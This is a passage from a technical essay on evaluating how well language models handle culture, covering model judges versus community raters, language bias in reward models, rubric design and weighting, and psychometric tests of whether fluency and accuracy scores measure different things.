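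The raters' objections ranged from factual errors to a lack of local detail. One story treated *umxhentso*, an AmaXhosa dance, as a food. A Mozambican rater objected to a character who wore a hat in hospital, which Mozambicans consider disrespectful. The Mozambican stories were fluent, but they were in Brazilian Portuguese, which uses gerunds frequently. Other stories had no errors but almost no local detail. An AmaXhosa rater said of one that anybody from any culture could have told it.

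Five model judges, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, then scored the same text and pictures on the same scale. The table shows how closely their scores followed the community's. It also gives GPT-5.5's average score for each community, calculated from its average difference from the raters' scores.

| Community | Raters' average | GPT-5.5's average | Correlation with raters, five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
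| Luo | 65.6 | 62 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Hausa | 57.4 | 60 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Kikuyu | 76.2 | 61 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Xichangana | 24.5 | 61 | 0.39–0.51 |
| AmaXhosa | 62.8 | 63 | 0.26–0.40 |

Correlation measures whether a judge ranks the stories as the community does, and the average shows whether its scores are at the right level. The judges did well on both for the Luo stories. For the AmaXhosa stories, GPT-5.5's average was almost exactly right, but the model was poor at telling the better stories from the worse ones.

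All five judges scored the Xichangana stories too high, by 36 to 45 points on average. Ochieng and colleagues describe this as a bias that varies by community, and note that GPT-5.5 scored the Kikuyu stories about 15 points too low. A simpler description may be that GPT-5.5 and Kimi gave every community nearly the same score. GPT-5.5's averages were about 60 to 63 points and Kimi's about 58 to 63, while the communities' own averages ranged from 24.5 to 76.2. GPT-5.5 may have matched the AmaXhosa and Hausa averages only because those were near its usual score.

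Each community had only about 40 stories, so the correlations are imprecise. A measured correlation of 0.40 could easily reflect a true value anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. But even the lowest Luo correlation very likely reflects a true value of at least about 0.7, so the difference between the Luo and AmaXhosa results isn't just chance.

### When the raters disagree

A judge can't agree closely with raters who don't agree with each other. Ochieng and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly

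ICC = variation from real differences between stories / all variation in the scores.

The measure of rater agreement is 1 when raters give identical scores and close to 0 when scores depend more on the rater than on the story. For a single rater, it was 0.81 for the Hausa stories, between 0.60 and 0.63 for the Luo, AmaXhosa and Kikuyu stories, and only 0.33 for the Xichangana stories.

Disagreement limits how high a judge's correlation can be. If the judge itself made no random errors and ranked the stories perfectly, its expected correlation with the raters' average would be

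√(reliability of the raters' average).

Averaging over several raters cancels some of their disagreement. The reliability of the average was 0.66 for the four Xichangana raters, 0.77 for the two AmaXhosa raters and 0.91 for the six Luo raters, so the ceilings are about 0.81, 0.88 and 0.95. All five judges were far below the ceiling for the Xichangana and AmaXhosa stories, so disagreement among the raters explains only a small part of why their results differ from the Luo results.

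The raters' low agreement also can't explain why the judges scored the Xichangana stories so high. The ICC was low partly because the raters disliked nearly all the stories. Their scores had a standard deviation of only 4.5 points, which left little real variation to agree on. If one rater gives two stories 20 and 28 and another gives them 27 and 21, they disagree about which story is better, but a judge that gives both 60 is far too generous by either rater's standard.

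Raters in one community may also be stricter than those in another. Besides giving scores, the raters marked details that did or didn't fit their community. The AmaXhosa raters said 43% of the details they marked in the pictures didn't fit, compared with 33% for the Xichangana raters, yet the AmaXhosa raters' average score was 38 points higher. So the Xichangana stories may not have been as much worse as the scores suggest. The model judges clearly didn't apply the Xichangana raters' standard, but a larger group of raters might have been less strict.

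### The language of the text

A text's score can depend on its language even when the content stays the same. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had four prompted judges and four reward models score RewardBench's questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations.

The prompted judges' average scores differed between languages by up to half a point on a 1-to-5 scale. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest. The reward models similarly gave higher scores to languages with less text on the web (a rank correlation of −0.81). This is surprising because models are generally worse at those languages.

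The usual test of a judge, whether it picks the better of two answers, can't reveal the problem. As a simplification, suppose that

score = quality of the answer + bonus for the language.

If a judge gives Hindi answers a bonus, the better of two Hindi answers still wins because both get it, but the bonus helps Hindi answers pass when a developer sets one pass mark for all languages. One reward model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so it seemed reliable in both. At the same pass mark, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One bad answer to a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and failed, but its Ukrainian translation scored 3.57 and passed.

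Zhou and colleagues suspect that evaluators are more lenient when they are unsure what good text looks like in a language. Languages in which the text was harder for the models to predict did get higher scores. But language still predicted the score after the researchers controlled for predictability, and in ordinary chat, the less predictable answers within a single language tended to score lower. Uncertainty is therefore at best part of the explanation. Professional translators may also have improved on the English originals, which could help explain the low English scores but not why Hindi scored higher than Italian.

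Two somewhat newer judges showed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.55 to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.71 to 1.28 for Qwen3-32B. Neither is a leading model now, so the effect could be smaller or larger in today's best judges. Subtracting each language's average shift removed about 61% of the difference in pass rates.

On any cultural benchmark that compares absolute scores across languages, a model could seem to know more about Indian customs than Italian ones just because it answered in Hindi.

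### When the judge has a reference answer

The best result for a model judge comes from *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), which uses questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, such as whether it is appropriate in China to call older people by their first names. GPT-4o scored models' answers from 1 to 10, and its scores correlated with native speakers' scores at 0.93. That is as high as the correlations between the native speakers themselves (0.89 to 0.93).

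GPT-4o's prompt included a reference answer from a person, so it only had to check for a match. The instructions also told the human raters to rely on the reference and to score any answer with wrong information below 6. Because the raters and GPT-4o compared the same answers with the same reference, they would agree even where the reference was wrong.

The answers probably also varied greatly in quality. On the Arabic test questions, GPT-4o gave the small model Mistral-7B an average of 2.1 and itself 8.1. With a range that wide, a judge can get a high correlation by separating very bad answers from good ones, without noticing finer differences. The figure of 0.93 is good evidence that a judge can mark answers to short cultural questions with an answer key, but we can infer little from it about how the same judge would do without one.

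Native raters may also need the answer key. Guo and colleagues asked local people whether they knew the answers without looking them up. They said they knew 87% to 100% of the answers about social norms and everyday common sense, but only 17% of those about Japanese cultural entities, such as particular places or works, and 20% of those about Arabic language and proverbs. Someone who grew up in a culture can usually tell that a story feels wrong, but may be no better than an outsider at checking a date or an old saying.

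### Why the results differ

Only the judge in *CARE* agreed closely with people about content, most likely because it had a reference answer and the judge in the Igbo benchmark did not. Both judges were from about the same period and scored answers to questions about customs. Language could also explain the difference, since Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, the languages in *CARE*, all have far more written text than Igbo. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run one judge on the same answers with and without the reference answer.

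An answer key is most useful for thin errors, because it can list the facts that an answer should contain. Nobody can list every detail that would make a story set in Maputo convincing. The judges of the African stories had only a general scale and a list of details to look for, such as food, clothing and forms of address. A judge could easily find such details in a story without noticing that they didn't belong together. The Luo and Hausa results show, however, that judges can sometimes rank stories well without a key.

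Language bias doesn't explain the high Xichangana scores. Those stories were in Portuguese, which has plenty of text on the web, and judges tend to give lower scores in such languages. A shift of half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is also only about 12 points out of 100, and the judges' scores were 36 to 45 points too high. The bias could have contributed to the Igbo judge's high scores, but that judge overrated content much more than language.

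The choice of raters and the question they answer matter too. For *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) collected expected behaviours for 22 Arab countries, which often differ. Saudi Arabia and Libya prohibit alcohol, while Lebanon is fairly relaxed about it, so a Lebanese rater could approve an answer that would be a serious mistake in Saudi Arabia. The researchers therefore recruited two or three annotators for each country, nearly all of whom live there. A second expert checked a sample of the judgements on whether a behaviour was right for the country and agreed with 90.1% of them. That figure isn't corrected for chance, and choosing between two specific behaviours is much easier than scoring a whole story from 0 to 100. Even so, raters in the African study might have agreed more on narrower questions.

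Liang and colleagues then used a model judge to score answers from 1 to 5. It gave Claude Sonnet 4 an average of 4.87 for cultural appropriateness in Arabic. The model may deserve that score, but it is so close to the maximum that the judge has hardly any room to give a better answer a higher score. GPT-5.5's averages for the African stories were also similar whether or not the community liked the stories. A high average from a judge is therefore weak evidence of cultural grounding until people from the relevant country have scored some of the same answers.

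## How rubrics try to separate language from content

Human raters and model judges both tend to overrate the content of well-written text, so many researchers score the writing separately. Designers of these rubrics have to choose the dimensions, define them, describe what earns each score, tell raters what to ignore and decide how to combine the scores. A mistake at any of these steps can let a text's wording make up for poor content.

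### Choosing the dimensions

In *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google Research (March 2026) propose a general design for testing how well models handle culture. They want a model to notice when a request depends on culture, work out which culture it concerns, and then answer competently. They call the last ability "cultural fluency", which has little to do with readable prose, and divide it into three parts.

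| Part | What it covers | Example of a request | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic fidelity | Accurate knowledge with good coverage | The main rituals of a Christian wedding in Kerala | Names the *minnukettu* ceremony and does not describe a generic Western wedding |
| Representational richness | The variety within a culture | A typical breakfast in India | Contrasts *parathas* in the north with *idli* and *dosa* in the south |
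| Pragmatic proficiency | Content, tone and register that suit the situation | "No worries" in a formal Japanese business email | Uses honorific language instead of translating literally |

None of the three dimensions covers grammar or readability. Dev and colleagues warn that a model can seem culturally competent just because it converses fluently in the local language, so they had good reason not to reward fluency. But a rater impressed by the prose has no separate place to score it, and may raise the score on one of the three dimensions instead.

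The Igbo benchmark by Uzor and colleagues adopts these three parts, adds linguistic quality as a fourth, and defines the score levels that the Google framework leaves open. Scoring language separately keeps credit for the writing apart from credit for the knowledge, but it also gives language two of the eight total points.

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, examines whether a model's answers read like a native speaker's in 47 language varieties, including Kenyan Swahili and Hindi written in Latin letters.

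| Dimension | Question for the rater |
|---|---|
| Fluency | Is the answer coherent, clear and grammatical? |
| Tone | Is it helpful, insightful, engaging and fair? |
| Localized tone | Does it use local expressions and show cultural sensitivity? |
| Localized factuality | Is it factual, complete and grounded in the local context? |

This design separates sounding local from being accurate about local facts, which "cultural alignment" often combines. An answer can get a local holiday wrong while sounding local, or describe it correctly but read like a foreign guidebook.

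### Definitions that leak

A definition leaks when a text can gain or lose points on one dimension because of a property that belongs to another. "Richness" is especially prone to this. Here are two invented answers to the question about breakfast in India:

- Dawn breaks over India in a golden symphony of spice, steam and ancestral warmth.
- Many people in the north eat *parathas*, while *idli* and *dosa* are common in the south.

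One text may have linguistic richness and another representational richness, so a rater who saw only the word "richness" could reasonably give either one a high score.

Published definitions also disagree on what kind of content counts. Richness means variety in the Google framework and depth in the Igbo benchmark, so a detailed account of one region's breakfast would fall short under the Google definition but could do well under the Igbo one. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a "content richness" dimension for Chinese greetings that covers emotional depth as well as personal information. A warm phrase that would suit anybody might earn some of the same credit as a detail about the recipient.

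*MENLO* mixes language with content when scoring both fluency and tone. Its top score for fluency calls for word choices that "enhance clarity and depth", while an answer with plain or basic sentences fits the description of a 3. This makes linguistic richness part of fluency, so a short, simple answer that any native speaker would find natural may lose two points. One of its scales for tone lists inaccurate answers under a score of 1 and complete, accurate information under a 4. False claims should therefore lower the score, but a low score doesn't show whether the answer was cold or wrong.

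The Google framework has a similar problem with a request for a social media post about a new coffee shop in Naples. A good post might mention *caffè sospeso*, the custom of paying for a coffee that a stranger will drink later. The framework counts this as pragmatic proficiency, although a model can't mention the custom without knowing about it. Some overlap is unavoidable. Using the wrong honorific in Japanese is both a language error and a cultural one, and unless the rubric assigns it to one dimension, the same mistake can be penalized twice.

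### Describing what earns each score

Besides a definition of each dimension, raters need to know what separates a 3 from a 4. *MENLO* describes all five levels of its scale, and the table summarizes three of them for localized factuality.

| Aspect | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Obvious errors or inventions | No obvious errors, but some claims may mislead | Completely accurate |
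| Local relevance | Misses the basic local context | Understands the context but may miss nuances | Specific, with depth even for a local reader |
| Completeness | Lacks crucial information | Sufficient, but may lack depth | Covers everything and adds helpful context |

These descriptions are much more useful than the word "factuality" alone, but a rater still has to combine three judgements into one number, and the scale doesn't explain how. A completely accurate answer that leaves out something crucial matches the 5 on accuracy and the 1 on completeness. One rater might give it a 3, while another might treat the omission as decisive and give it a 1.

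The top level also favours detailed answers, because the scale rewards rich information and added context. One published example is a question in Swedish about a food stand in Helsingborg known for its "night food", and about the cultural or historical meaning of that food. One answer, which received a 5, suggests that the custom goes back to dock workers, factory workers and sailors, but gives no source. The other, which received a 3, names a pizza restaurant that stays open late and says that night food has no particular cultural or historical meaning in Helsingborg. The raters may have had good local reasons for these scores. But if a custom has no special history, an honest answer will look thin next to one that supplies a plausible history.

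Raters agreed closely on all four dimensions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.82 for fluency, 0.86 for tone, 0.83 for localized tone and 0.84 for localized factuality. Agreement was much harder to reach in a pilot study, where Whitehouse and colleagues themselves struggled to score localized tone consistently in five languages they speak. They then rewrote the guidelines and prompts and built a new annotation tool. In those five languages, the share of rating pairs within one point of each other rose from 75% to 84%, although in Italian it fell from 79% to 71%. Because several things changed at once, the improvement can't be credited to the clearer score descriptions alone. The researchers also screened out unreliable annotators.

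The two measures of agreement are hard to reconcile. Across languages and dimensions, 20% of pairs of ratings differed by two points or more. Given the spread of scores, an alpha based on squared differences should be at most about 0.75, but the reported average is 0.84. Perhaps the researchers calculated alpha on a cleaner set of ratings.

Each prompt in *MENLO* belongs to one of the four dimensions, and raters scored each answer only on that dimension. Readers therefore can't tell from the ratings whether an answer that scored high on fluency would also have scored high on factuality because of its fluency. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the rubric separates language from content.

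### Telling the rater what to ignore

Some rubric designers list what a score should exclude. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, wrote two judging prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The fluency prompt covers grammar, coherence, natural phrasing and anything that makes a text hard to follow. It excludes relevance, factual truth and preferences about style, so the score should not fall for a false claim or rise for an ornate sentence. The relevance prompt covers the topic, the genre and the user's explicit instructions, and excludes polish.

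This fluency prompt is a cleaner measure of language than the fluency scale in *MENLO* because it doesn't reward sophistication. But it can't exclude content completely, because coherence depends partly on whether one claim follows from another. A text that contradicts itself is hard to follow even if its sentences are well written.

Neither prompt checks whether the answer is true, either. Suppose someone asks how Ethiopian hosts make coffee, and the answer says in good English that they use imported Brazilian beans. It is readable, on topic and in the right form, so it should get full marks from both prompts. This omission was acceptable for Anand and colleagues, who wanted to know whether changing a model's style had damaged its writing. An evaluation of knowledge can safely leave truth out of the fluency score only if another score includes it.

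Such instructions may not work anyway. They made little difference to the judges that Hu and colleagues tested.

### Adding up the scores

The Igbo benchmark's total gives each dimension equal weight. Other rubrics use unequal weights, which can make it even easier for good writing to hide bad content. Wei and colleagues give the following weights to the five dimensions of their greeting rubric, each scored from 1 to 3:

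total = 0.30 × language quality + 0.30 × creativity + 0.15 × emotional resonance + 0.15 × cultural appropriateness + 0.10 × content richness

A greeting passes if its total is at least 2. Suppose that a witty birthday greeting promises an elderly host a new clock. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds like attending someone's deathbed or funeral, so the greeting would deserve the lowest score for cultural appropriateness. If it got full marks for everything else, its total would be

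0.85 × 3 + 0.15 × 1 = 2.70.

On a scale where the worst possible greeting gets 0% and the best gets 100%, that is (2.70 − 1)/2, or 85%.

A greeting with top scores for language and creativity would pass even with the lowest score for the other three dimensions, because its total would be 0.60 × 3 + 0.40 × 1 = 2.2. A moving, personal and culturally perfect greeting in poor, unoriginal language would fail, with a total of 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 3 = 1.8.

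These weights may suit greetings, which people send mainly to please, but they let a greeting pass with the lowest score for cultural appropriateness. Human evaluators passed 95.0% of the common festival greetings from the best model that Wei and colleagues trained, compared with 57.6% before training. That is a large overall improvement, but the pass rate doesn't show how many of the greetings were culturally appropriate.

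A dimension's weight also differs from its influence. If nearly every model writes perfectly, the language score adds the same amount to nearly every total and hardly affects the ranking, but it still brings every text closer to the pass mark. In the greeting rubric, perfect language alone supplies 0.9 of the 2 points needed to pass.

### Sums, minimums and gates

Designers can use other rules to keep good prose from offsetting false content. Two invented answers about the Ethiopian coffee ceremony, scored from 0 to 2 on each of four dimensions, illustrate how these rules differ.

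| Answer | Accuracy | Depth | Language | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished but false | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Plain but true | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The minimum rule takes the lowest of the four scores. Gating makes credit for the other dimensions depend on accuracy, either by cancelling the total when accuracy is 0 or by capping it. The next table shows each rule's result as a percentage of the maximum score. The last column shows the true answer's result when the judge wrongly gives it 0 for accuracy.

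| Rule | Polished but false | Plain but true | True answer after the judge's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 63% | 63% | 38% |
| Weighted mean (language and fit 30% each, accuracy and depth 20% each) | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Weighted mean (accuracy 40%, the rest 20% each) | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Minimum | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gate that cancels the total | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| Gate that caps the total at 30% | 30% | 63% | 30% |

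With a sum or a weighted mean, points for prose can always offset points for accuracy. When depth is equal, the true answer wins only if

accuracy weight × accuracy lead > language weight × language deficit + fit weight × fit deficit.

Here the true answer scores 2 points higher on accuracy and 1 point lower on each of the other two criteria, so the answers tie when all three have equal weight. A designer can raise the weight for accuracy until the true answer scores higher overall, but the weight needed depends on how much better the false answers are written.

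The minimum prevents this trade but treats all faults alike. If the true answer were in broken English and got 0 for language, both answers would get 0%. The minimum also ignores improvements on all but the weakest dimension. Gating is better suited to fluent but shallow text, because only the content score can cancel the other scores. The limit *HoWToBench* sets for answers with factual errors works similarly.

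The disadvantage of gating is that everything then depends on the accuracy score. Suppose the judge wrongly fails a true answer 20% of the time, as in the last column of the table. The answer loses 2 of its 5 points under the sum and all 5 under the gate that cancels the total. The random variation this adds to its score is

standard deviation = points lost × √(0.2 × 0.8),

or 0.8 points for the sum and 2.0 for the gate. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so the gate would need (2.0/0.8)², or about six times as many, to average out these mistakes equally well. A cap is less drastic, since a mistake costs less, but a polished false answer keeps some of its credit.

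Scoring more answers doesn't help if the judge's mistakes favour polished text, because the gate then lets through answers it should stop. A gate based on the model judge's scores for the Igbo answers would have let through many that the linguist scored 0. A strict gate therefore makes most sense where accuracy is scored by people who know the subject or against a reliable answer key.

Dev and colleagues doubt that a single number can represent cultural intelligence. They would let developers weight the parts to suit the product, such as by giving less weight to global diversity in a model meant for one country. As a common unit, they suggest the expected number of errors in a given number of requests, or the time until a model's first error. If a false claim counts as an error, good writing can't make up for it. Someone still has to decide what counts as an error, and how to compare a wrong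 date with an insulting form of address.

### How judges apply a written rubric

Whitehouse and colleagues tested whether score descriptions help model judges. Eight models, including o3 and GPT-4.1, scored answers with either the full descriptions or only the names of the five levels. The researchers compared the models' scores with the human scores using macro-F1, the average of the F1 values for the five levels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

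When the judges saw one answer at a time, the descriptions raised macro-F1 by an average of 4.3 points. GPT-4.1 gained 10 points and o3 only 1. Showing the judges a second answer to the same prompt, along with the descriptions, added about 9 more points. With both answers in view, the descriptions made less than a point of difference on average, and three of the eight models did slightly worse with them. Comparing answers apparently helped the judges more than the written standard did. These are older models, and newer ones may make better use of a rubric.

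The judges were worst at scoring localized factuality. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the Qwen models, had a macro-F1 of 43.1 for tone but only 22.5 for localized factuality, and the others showed the same pattern. Training it on the human ratings improved its scoring of the other three dimensions but barely helped with this one. The researchers then used a trained judge to improve a model's answers, but left out localized factuality because the judge scored it so poorly. The model therefore learned from scores for language and tone but not for local facts. Across ten languages, human raters' scores rose by an average of 0.36 points out of 5, while a separate model judge's scores rose by 0.86. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that the judges favour a caricature of native style.

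Newer judges apply the same criteria similarly to one another, but often differently from people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, published in September 2026 and later extended, compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, on identical criteria. On all seven sets of texts with graded scores, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, whether they saw one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. The table shows the average weighted kappa for four of the sets.

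| Texts | Between judges | Between judges and human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Essays by language learners | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Replies in conversations about a topic | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The judges also made the same mistakes. When Jev was confident and wrong, the other three judges gave the same wrong score 96% of the time, compared with the 50% or so expected if their errors had been independent.

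One possible reason is that human raters use conventions that nobody wrote into the criteria. They put 36.3% of the scores for learners' essays in the top two levels, while none of these judges put more than 4.2% there. The label for the top grammar level refers to native-like writing. A teacher who has seen many learners' essays may apply that label generously, but a judge that has only the text may take it literally. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the errors, so it remains a guess. It also doesn't fit a fifth judge, Perplexity's Decider, which was given the same level descriptions and exactly matched the human label 51.0% of the time, about as often as individual raters matched their colleagues (51.4%). The other judges matched it 13% to 30% of the time.

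Human labels aren't always a fair test of whether a judge has followed the rubric. In HelpSteer2, the labels for correctness correlate at 0.94 with those for overall helpfulness. A judge that scored correctness strictly as defined could therefore disagree with the labels because something other than correctness had influenced the annotators.

### Criteria written by models

If models interpret human criteria differently from people, they might do better with criteria of their own. For the GER-Eval project, described in *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write scoring criteria for four kinds of text and then apply them. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, are now old. They usually produced five to eight criteria per task, most of which corresponded to human ones, but the criteria varied by model. For conversations, GPT-4o's criteria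 included depth, humour and politeness, while Llama's included fluency and contextual understanding.

The researchers then checked whether different models gave similar scores when using Llama's criteria. The table shows the intraclass correlation for criteria Llama wrote for conversations, for summaries of biomedical papers, or for both.

| Criterion | Conversations | Biomedical summaries |
|---|---|---|
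| Fluency | 0.81 | – |
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Relevance | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Clarity | – | −0.02 |
| Accuracy | – | 0.07 |
| Completeness | – | 0.19 |

When the models used human-written criteria and no examples, their scores had correlations with people's scores of 0.77 to 0.81 for conversations, 0.31 to 0.65 for assistant replies, 0.24 to 0.55 for news summaries, and only −0.09 to 0.30 for biomedical summaries.

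Siro and colleagues conclude that models judge language reliably but not facts. The results for the biomedical summaries don't show such a clear split. Agreement was as poor on clarity and coherence as on accuracy, so a lack of medical knowledge can't fully explain the disagreement. The human scores for these summaries cover readability, coherence, redundancy and informativeness, but not accuracy. The summaries may also have been similar in quality, which would lower the intraclass correlation. The experiment does show that a model can write a sensible definition of accuracy that other models can't apply consistently.

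## How to test whether two scores measure different things

A rubric with separate scores for fluency and accuracy may still measure only one thing. If raters score 500 texts and the two scores correlate at 0.60, the cause could be a halo effect, or the better-written texts could really be more accurate. Thorndike inferred a halo effect when ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, because common sense suggested a much lower figure. Common sense is little help with fluency and accuracy, since nobody knows in advance how closely they go together in a given set of texts.

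### Two dimensions and two kinds of scorer

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Every score reflects both the trait and the method, so a single method can't show how much each contributes. In the invented matrix below, the traits are fluency and accuracy, and the methods are human raters and a model judge.

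| | People: fluency | People: accuracy | Judge: fluency | Judge: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: fluency | (0.80) | | | |
| People: accuracy | 0.60 | (0.70) | | |
| Judge: fluency | 0.65 | 0.30 | (0.90) | |
| Judge: accuracy | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.70 | (0.85) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well each score agrees with a second scoring by the same method. The other figures should meet three requirements.

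| Requirement | Figures to compare | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| People and the judge agree on the same dimension | 0.65 and 0.45 should be well above 0 | Yes |
| That agreement is stronger than the correlation between different dimensions from different scorers | 0.65 and 0.45 should exceed 0.30 and 0.35 | Yes |
| It is also stronger than the correlation between different dimensions from the same scorer | 0.65 and 0.45 should exceed 0.60 (people) and 0.70 (judge) | Only 0.65 against 0.60 |

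The first requirement tests convergent validity, and the other two test discriminant validity. (A fourth, that the dimensions relate to each other in the same pattern whoever scores them, needs at least three dimensions.)

The accuracy scores fail the third requirement. The judge's accuracy score correlates more strongly with its own fluency score (0.70) than with people's accuracy score (0.45). Fluency and accuracy correlate at 0.60 or 0.70 when the same scorer gives both scores, but only at 0.30 or 0.35 when different scorers do. If the scores are similarly reliable, this difference suggests that about half of the higher correlation comes from using the same scorer.

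Real matrices often look like this. In one that Campbell and Fiske reprint, peers rated 166 people on intelligence and effort, and researchers also measured both objectively. The two peer ratings correlated with each other at 0.66, but the two objective measures correlated at only 0.10. Peer-rated intelligence correlated at 0.46 with measured intelligence and also with measured effort, so the 0.46 is weak evidence that peers were judging intelligence in particular.

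If a paper reports only how well a judge agrees with people on each dimension, readers can't tell whether the judge's accuracy scores also follow people's fluency scores. In the invented example, the paper would report 0.65 for fluency and 0.45 for accuracy. Readers might conclude that the judge measures accuracy moderately well, without learning that its accuracy scores follow people's fluency scores almost as closely (0.35).

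The matrix also depends on how independent the methods are. If people and the judge both give polished texts extra marks for accuracy, people's fluency scores will correlate with the judge's accuracy scores even if those texts are no more accurate. The 0.30 and 0.35 could therefore reflect a real relationship or a halo effect that both scorers share. Two model judges are an especially weak choice, since judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. Checking claims against an answer key would give a much more independent accuracy score.

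### Allowing for noisy scores

Random error lowers correlations, which makes two scores look more different than they are. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second).

For the human scores in the example, this gives

0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.70) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

The raters' two scores are therefore much harder to tell apart than 0.60 suggests. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, suggest checking the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the corrected correlation. They see no evidence of a problem below 0.8, a marginal problem from 0.8 to 0.9, a moderate one from 0.9 to 1, and a severe one at 1 or above. An estimate of 0.80 indicates at least a marginal problem, because the upper limit of its interval must be higher.

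The correction removes random noise but not halo, because it assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. That assumption is false if a rater's liking for a text raises both scores. Applied to people's fluency scores and the judge's accuracy scores, the correction gives 0.35 / √(0.80 × 0.85), or about 0.42. The same two dimensions therefore seem closely or only moderately related, depending on who supplied the scores. The corrected value can exceed 1, in which case Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, advises reporting it as 1.0.

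When raters answer several questions about each dimension, researchers often use the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT):

One way to test whether two scores measure different things is to calculate the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), where HTMT = average correlation between questions on different dimensions / √(average correlation among questions on the first dimension × average correlation among questions on the second).

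Suppose that raters answer three questions about fluency and three about accuracy. The fluency questions have an average correlation of 0.64 with one another and the accuracy questions 0.49, while questions on different dimensions correlate at 0.50. Then

HTMT = 0.50 / √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.50 / 0.56 = 0.89.

This value is above the usual threshold of 0.85, so the two sets of questions do not separate fluency from accuracy well enough. Some researchers use a looser threshold of 0.90, which this rubric would just pass.

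Despite its name, HTMT doesn't require more than one method. Rönkkö and Cho prove that it is a correlation corrected with a reliability formula that treats all the questions on a dimension as equally good. When they simulated questions of very uneven quality and set the true correlation at 0.80, the average HTMT was 0.88. A rubric with one excellent question and two poor ones could therefore fail the 0.85 test even though its dimensions are distinct enough to pass.

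No correlation threshold is enough by itself to show whether two scores measure different things. Rönkkö and Cho describe two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below it, each showing zero outside its range. Both measure temperature, but their readings correlate at only about 0.45. Similarly, a score that varies only among bad texts and one that varies only among good texts could seem to measure different things even though both measure the same quality.

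### Factor analysis and residual halo

Rubrics often have too many dimensions to compare easily in pairs. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables, or factors, that would explain the correlations among all the scores. A single factor may be enough if fluency, accuracy and depth all rise and fall together, but two factors will fit better if the fluency questions form one group and the accuracy questions another.

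A single strong factor could reflect real overall quality or the rater's general impression. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. One general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variation in the scores, while the difference between mechanical and electrical knowledge accounted for little more than a tenth. The general factor could reflect workshop experience, which the test should measure, or merely skill at taking multiple-choice tests. Telling these explanations apart would require more varied methods.

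A simple model for one rater's scores shows why the ambiguity arises:

fluency score = a × F + h × H + error

accuracy score = b × A + k × H + error

F and A are the text's actual fluency and accuracy. H is the part of the rater's impression that neither F nor A explains. The weights a, b, h and k, called loadings, show how strongly each factor influences a score. If every score and factor has a variance of 1, H is unrelated to F and A, and the errors are unrelated to everything else, then

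correlation between the scores = a × b × φ + h × k,

where φ (phi) is the real correlation between fluency and accuracy. With a = b = 0.7, φ = 0.6 and h = k = 0.55, the scores correlate at about 0.60, and half of that is halo. With a = b = 0.8, φ = 0.94 and no halo at all, they also correlate at 0.60. No analysis of this one correlation can tell the two cases apart.

For any number of scores, Rönkkö and Cho write the general model as

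Σ = ΛΦΛ′ + Ψ,

where Σ contains the correlations among the scores, Λ the loadings, Φ the correlations among the factors, and Ψ the error. The rater's impression can be one of the factors.

Factor analysis can also go wrong when a rubric's definitions overlap. If a fluency question also rewards "depth", but the model assumes it reflects fluency alone, the analysis attributes the overlap to a correlation between the factors. In Rönkkö and Cho's simulations, one such question raised the average estimated correlation from 0.70 to 0.82, and two raised it to 0.89. Allowing for the overlap in the model brought the estimate back to about 0.70.

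A full model has a factor for each dimension and one for each scorer, but software often fails to fit it. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the model can produce impossible results, such as negative variances, even on artificial data designed to suit it. They recommend the simpler procedure of estimating the correlations with measurement error removed and then testing Campbell and Fiske's requirements on them.

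Another approach is to measure halo by what is left over. If an independent source, such as a panel of experts, has scored the same texts, a researcher can use the experts' scores to predict each of the rater's scores and subtract the predictions:

residual halo = correlation between (fluency score − predicted fluency score) and (accuracy score − predicted accuracy score).

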